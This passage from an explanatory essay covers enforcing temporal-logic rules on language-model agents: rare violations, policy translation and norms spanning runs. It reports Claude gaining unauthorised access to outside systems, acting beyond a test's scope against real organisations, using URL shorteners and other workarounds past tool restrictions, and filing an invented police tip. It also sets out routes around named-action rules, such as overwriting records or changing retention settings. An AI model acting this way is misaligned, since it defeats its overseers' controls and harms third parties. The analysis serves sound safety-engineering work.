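Long histories are also manageable. In the game that Anand and colleagues build from a manual, each position stores only the requirements that the rest of the run must still meet. If each batch of records needs its own approval, a run with 500 batches needs 500 small automata in parallel, which take very little memory. The software can put the current state in the prompt so the model doesn't have to find an approval 900 calls back. A checker that only updates a state also avoids the decay of gradient weight over long horizons, which is a serious problem for some smoothed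 scores.

A bigger practical problem is that GRPO, the method used to train the AgentLTL model, needs several runs of the same prompt. A real approver who is asked the same question 16 times can't be expected to give independent answers, and a record deleted in one run will be missing in the next. Training therefore needs simulated tools and people. Elkoussy and Perez leave open whether their findings with simple arithmetic tools carry over to tools with random outputs and partial failures.

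Real tools also make interruptions risky. Elkoussy and Perez warn that stopping a multi-step transaction halfway can leave a system in an inconsistent state. If the database agent moves records by copying them and then deleting the originals, a gate that blocks the deletion leaves two copies of each record. Requiring approval before the copying starts would avoid this, but whoever writes the rule has to know that the two steps belong together.

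Most of these problems are largely a matter of engineering, because better simulators and reversible transactions would ease them. The derivative will still be missing, but policy gradient methods can train agents without it.

### Violations too rare to learn from

If 1 run in 1,000 breaks the rule, the chance that a GRPO group of 16 runs contains a violation is 1 − 0.999^16, or about 1.6%. In the other groups, every run gets the same reward from the rule, so the rule doesn't affect the update. The other parts of the reward still vary, and training still favours whatever finishes the task.

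The table shows how quickly the signal disappears. The third column is based on the 4,800 runs that Elkoussy and Perez generated during training. The last column gives the number of violation-free runs needed to show, with 95% confidence, that the true violation rate is below the one in the first column.

| Runs that break the rule | Groups of 16 with a violation | Expected violations in 4,800 runs | Clean runs needed |
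|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 81% | 480 | 29 |
| 1 in 100 | 15% | 48 | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1.6% | 4.8 | 2,995 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.16% | 0.5 | 29,956 |

The last column gives the n that solves (1 − rate)^n = 0.05, which is roughly 3 divided by the rate. If one violation occurs among the runs, the number of runs needed for the lowest rate rises from about 30,000 to about 47,000. If each run has 1,000 tool calls, even a test with no violations requires 30 million calls.

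Small risks also accumulate over long tasks. If each step independently has a 0.001 chance of failure, the chance of at least one failure in 1,000 steps is 1 − 0.999^1000, or 63%. To keep the risk for the whole run at 1%, the agent would need a risk of about 0.00001 per step. If the steps aren't independent, as when only some runs follow a hasty plan in the earlier example, the average risk per step doesn't determine how often long runs fail.

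Serious incidents can be rarer still. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which its language model Claude gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests that a misconfiguration had connected to the internet. Anthropic found three of them in about 141,000 transcripts of tests in which it believed Claude could have had internet access. The fourth was in transcripts that this search had missed. A later scan of about 481 million transcripts found the same four incidents and no others as severe. Most of those transcripts came from runs with little or no opportunity for such an incident, so 4 in 481 million is not a meaningful estimate of the risk.

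A well-chosen scenario can make violations common enough to study. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) examines a test by the UK government's AI Security Institute in which the model, Claude Mythos 5, had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The model had internet access and ran without the safeguards against cyberattacks that Anthropic applies to its generally released models. In 9 of 43 runs, it took actions outside the test's scope that affected real people and organisations. At that rate, 98% of groups of 16 runs would contain at least one violation. Training on such scenarios should use simulated targets.

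Scenarios also reduce the number of runs needed to measure how often an agent breaks a rule. Suppose that in at most 1 run in 100, the database agent comes under pressure to delete records while the approver is away. If 299 simulated runs of this scenario contain no violation, the agent breaks the rule in less than 1% of such runs, with 95% confidence. Violations in this situation then add less than 1 in 10,000 to the overall violation rate. Showing this without the scenario would take about 100 times as many runs. However, this method covers only the dangers that somebody thought to simulate, and only if the simulation is realistic.

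The local logic loss can train the model before any violation occurs, because it lowers the probability of a forbidden call even when the model chooses an allowed one. This works less well for models that write out their reasoning first. Suppose that in one run out of 1,000 the model wrongly writes that the approver has agreed, and is then almost certain to delete the records. In the other 999 runs, the probability of deletion just before each call is close to zero, so those runs show little sign of the problem.

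Training also stalls when no run succeeds. Elkoussy and Perez note that the compliance reward gives no signal if the model can't produce even part of the required trace, which may have happened with the nested loops that stayed at 0% correct. They suggest more structured practice and partial credit for subtasks. To reduce rare violations, the model needs practice in situations where failure is likely. Both are engineering problems, but no finite number of runs without a violation can prove that the risk is zero.

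### Forbidden results by unnamed routes

A predicate such as "the agent calls the delete tool" covers only one way of removing records. The database agent might also overwrite every field with blanks, run a deletion command through a general query tool, or shorten the retention period so that the database deletes the records overnight. None of these calls counts as X, so the automaton stays in "waiting" and the trace passes.

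Blocking only the action that a rule names can make other routes to the same result more likely. Suppose an agent would call the delete tool with probability 0.30, overwrite the records with probability 0.10 and ask for approval with probability 0.60. If a gate sets the probability of the delete call to zero and rescales the others, the probability of overwriting rises from 0.10 to about 0.14. Training that penalises only the delete call could have a similar effect, particularly if the task reward depends on the records being gone.

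Language-model agents do find such routes. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases in which Claude used URL-shortening services to get around limits in the tool it uses to fetch web pages. In other cases, it worked around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee, or exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server. Anthropic considers the real-world impact minimal. The report describes no temporal rules, so these cases don't test the method directly. However, a rule that compares the address in a call with a list of forbidden sites would not recognise a forbidden site behind a short link.

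The cases also don't show how common this behaviour is. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds*, notes that Anthropic gives neither the number of incidents nor the share of runs affected. According to Rijo, Anthropic says that its new tooling blocked every case in the report. That is encouraging, but the company already knew about those workarounds. Anthropic also switched off live internet access for its internal evaluations until it could confirm the monitoring was reliable, which removes many possible workarounds at once.

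The best defence is to define X by its result, or to forbid everything that isn't explicitly allowed. The fetch tool could check the final address after all redirects. The database could refuse all changes from the agent's account, whichever tool sends them, until it receives an approval. X would then be "any call that changes the data", and the agent wouldn't need a list of forbidden calls. The database rule would also block harmless updates, so engineers would have to grant exceptions.

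Unnamed routes are thus an engineering problem when the agent has a small, closed set of tools. But if a tool can run arbitrary code, Rice's theorem from computability theory implies that no checker can decide correctly for every program whether running it would delete a record. The agent can still run the code on an isolated copy first, where a checker can compare the data before and after. No such copy exists for the open internet, and many effects there never appear in the agent's log.

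### From a written policy to a formula

Most organisations write their policies in ordinary language, so somebody has to turn a rule like "don't delete anything without approval" into a formula and then connect the formula's predicates to actual tool calls. The second step, called grounding, has been harder to automate.

English, Walker and colleagues (2025), in *Verifiable Natural Language to Linear Temporal Logic Translation*, built a benchmark, VLTL-Bench, that measures the steps separately. One of its sentences tells a warehouse robot to "drop off the long chair to the loading dock". To get the formula right, a system has to work out that the long chair is the object named "bench" in the robot's software. In *GinSign*, English, Walker and colleagues (2025) treat grounding as a choice from a list. A small language model first chooses a predicate from those that the system defines, then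 chooses arguments of the right type. The table compares GinSign with NL2TL, the best system in the original test:

| What has to be correct | Traffic lights | Search and rescue | Warehouse |
|---|---|---|---|
| NL2TL: logical structure only | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| NL2TL: structure and grounding | 60.1% | 54.4% | 46.2% |
| GinSign: structure and grounding | 98.3% | 93.4% | 95.0% |

This is a large improvement, and it suggests that translation can be improved mostly through better engineering. But the test is fairly easy in one respect, because its sentences come from only 43 logical templates. GinSign identified 83–93% of predicates that were absent from its training data, compared with 100% of familiar ones, and a company with its own tools would be closer to the unfamiliar case. The language models in these comparisons, such as GPT-4.1 mini, are also much weaker than the best current ones.

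Even 95% accuracy per rule may not be enough for a long manual. If errors are independent, the chance that 20 rules are all correct is 36%.

Anand and colleagues cite studies by Czepa and colleagues (2019) and Greenman and colleagues (2023) as evidence that even experts find it difficult to formalise requirements correctly. MENTOR therefore uses one language model to translate the manual and another to write test traces and label them as compliant or not. A program reports every disagreement, and the models revise the formula or the label until they agree or reach a limit. Anand and colleagues say that agreement is evidence of a good translation but not proof. Both models could, for example, overlook the same exception in the manual.

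A policy may also have more than one reasonable translation. Brunello, Curaba and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language to First-Order Logic LLM-based Autoformalization*, survey translation into first-order logic, which has no built-in temporal operators. They show that "every student passed some exam" can become a formula about students and exams, or one with a single predicate, "passed some exam". Both can be correct, but the second can't record which exam a student passed. Similarly, a database rule whose only predicate is "approved" can't record which batch the approver meant. Brunello and colleagues found no work that explicitly evaluates the choice of vocabulary, so high translation scores don't show that the predicates are suitable.

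Users could judge examples instead of writing formulas. In *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* (2026), Roy and Huang keep a list of all formulas up to a certain size that fit the user's answers so far. The software finds a trace on which two of these formulas give different verdicts, asks the user whether the trace is acceptable, and removes every formula that gives the wrong verdict. To find out whether the user means strong or weak until, the software could show a trace with no approval and no deletion.

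The method identified all 36 target rules in the tests when it compared every remaining candidate. On average, it needed fewer than seven answers beyond an initial ten traces. But a program played the user, and it knew the correct rule and never made a mistake about a trace. The method also can't ask about a distinction that the vocabulary lacks. For example, if approvals carry no batch number, no question can reveal that the user wanted a separate approval for each batch.

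Even with better translation, someone with authority over an ambiguous policy has to decide what it means, such as whether one approval covers later batches and whether it expires. Elkoussy and Perez avoid automatic translation by writing rules directly in terms of tool calls, but they point out that domain experts would have to write the rules for real deployments, which takes time.

### Norms that one trace can't settle

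A formula over single traces cannot fully capture a norm such as equal treatment, which depends on comparing runs, whatever predicates it uses. Suppose an agent must treat two customers alike if their requests differ only in the customer's name, but it gives Anna a refund in one run and refuses Ben the same refund in another. Either decision could be acceptable alone, but together they break the norm. Because the formula is evaluated on each run separately, it must either accept both runs and miss the unequal treatment, or reject at least one and forbid a decision that would have been fine if both customers had received it.

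Hyperproperties are requirements on sets of traces. Elkoussy and Perez acknowledge that their language can't express them, and give non-interference between parallel tool calls as an example. Confidentiality can be another, because checking whether an agent's public replies depend on a secret requires comparing runs in which only the secret differs.

Engineers can work around this in a simulator by running the agent on both customers' requests, joining the two logs into one trace, and checking an ordinary formula that compares the decisions. They can also state the comparison directly in a logic such as HyperLTL, which can refer to several traces at once. But language models choose their actions partly at random. An agent that grants each customer a refund with probability 0.8 treats them equally, yet two independent runs give different decisions 32% of the time. The test therefore has to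 compare rates over many runs, which a gate can't do from the log of a single live run.

Other norms depend on facts that the log doesn't contain. In one case Rijo describes, Claude submitted an invented tip through a police department's online form. The log of a genuine tip could be identical, in which case no formula evaluated on the log could distinguish the two.

Intent raises the same problem. Two database agents might delete the same approved batch with the same calls, one to free up space and the other to hide an earlier mistake. Adding the model's written reasoning to the trace can help, but the model may not write down its real reason. Training against a classifier that looks for bad reasons could also teach the model not to write them down.

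The practical alternative is a stricter rule about actions, such as "never delete records of your own errors until an independent reviewer approves". This rule would delay some harmless deletions and still miss bad intentions in other situations. But if the database marks records of the agent's errors and logs the reviewer's decisions, a program can check the rule on a single trace.
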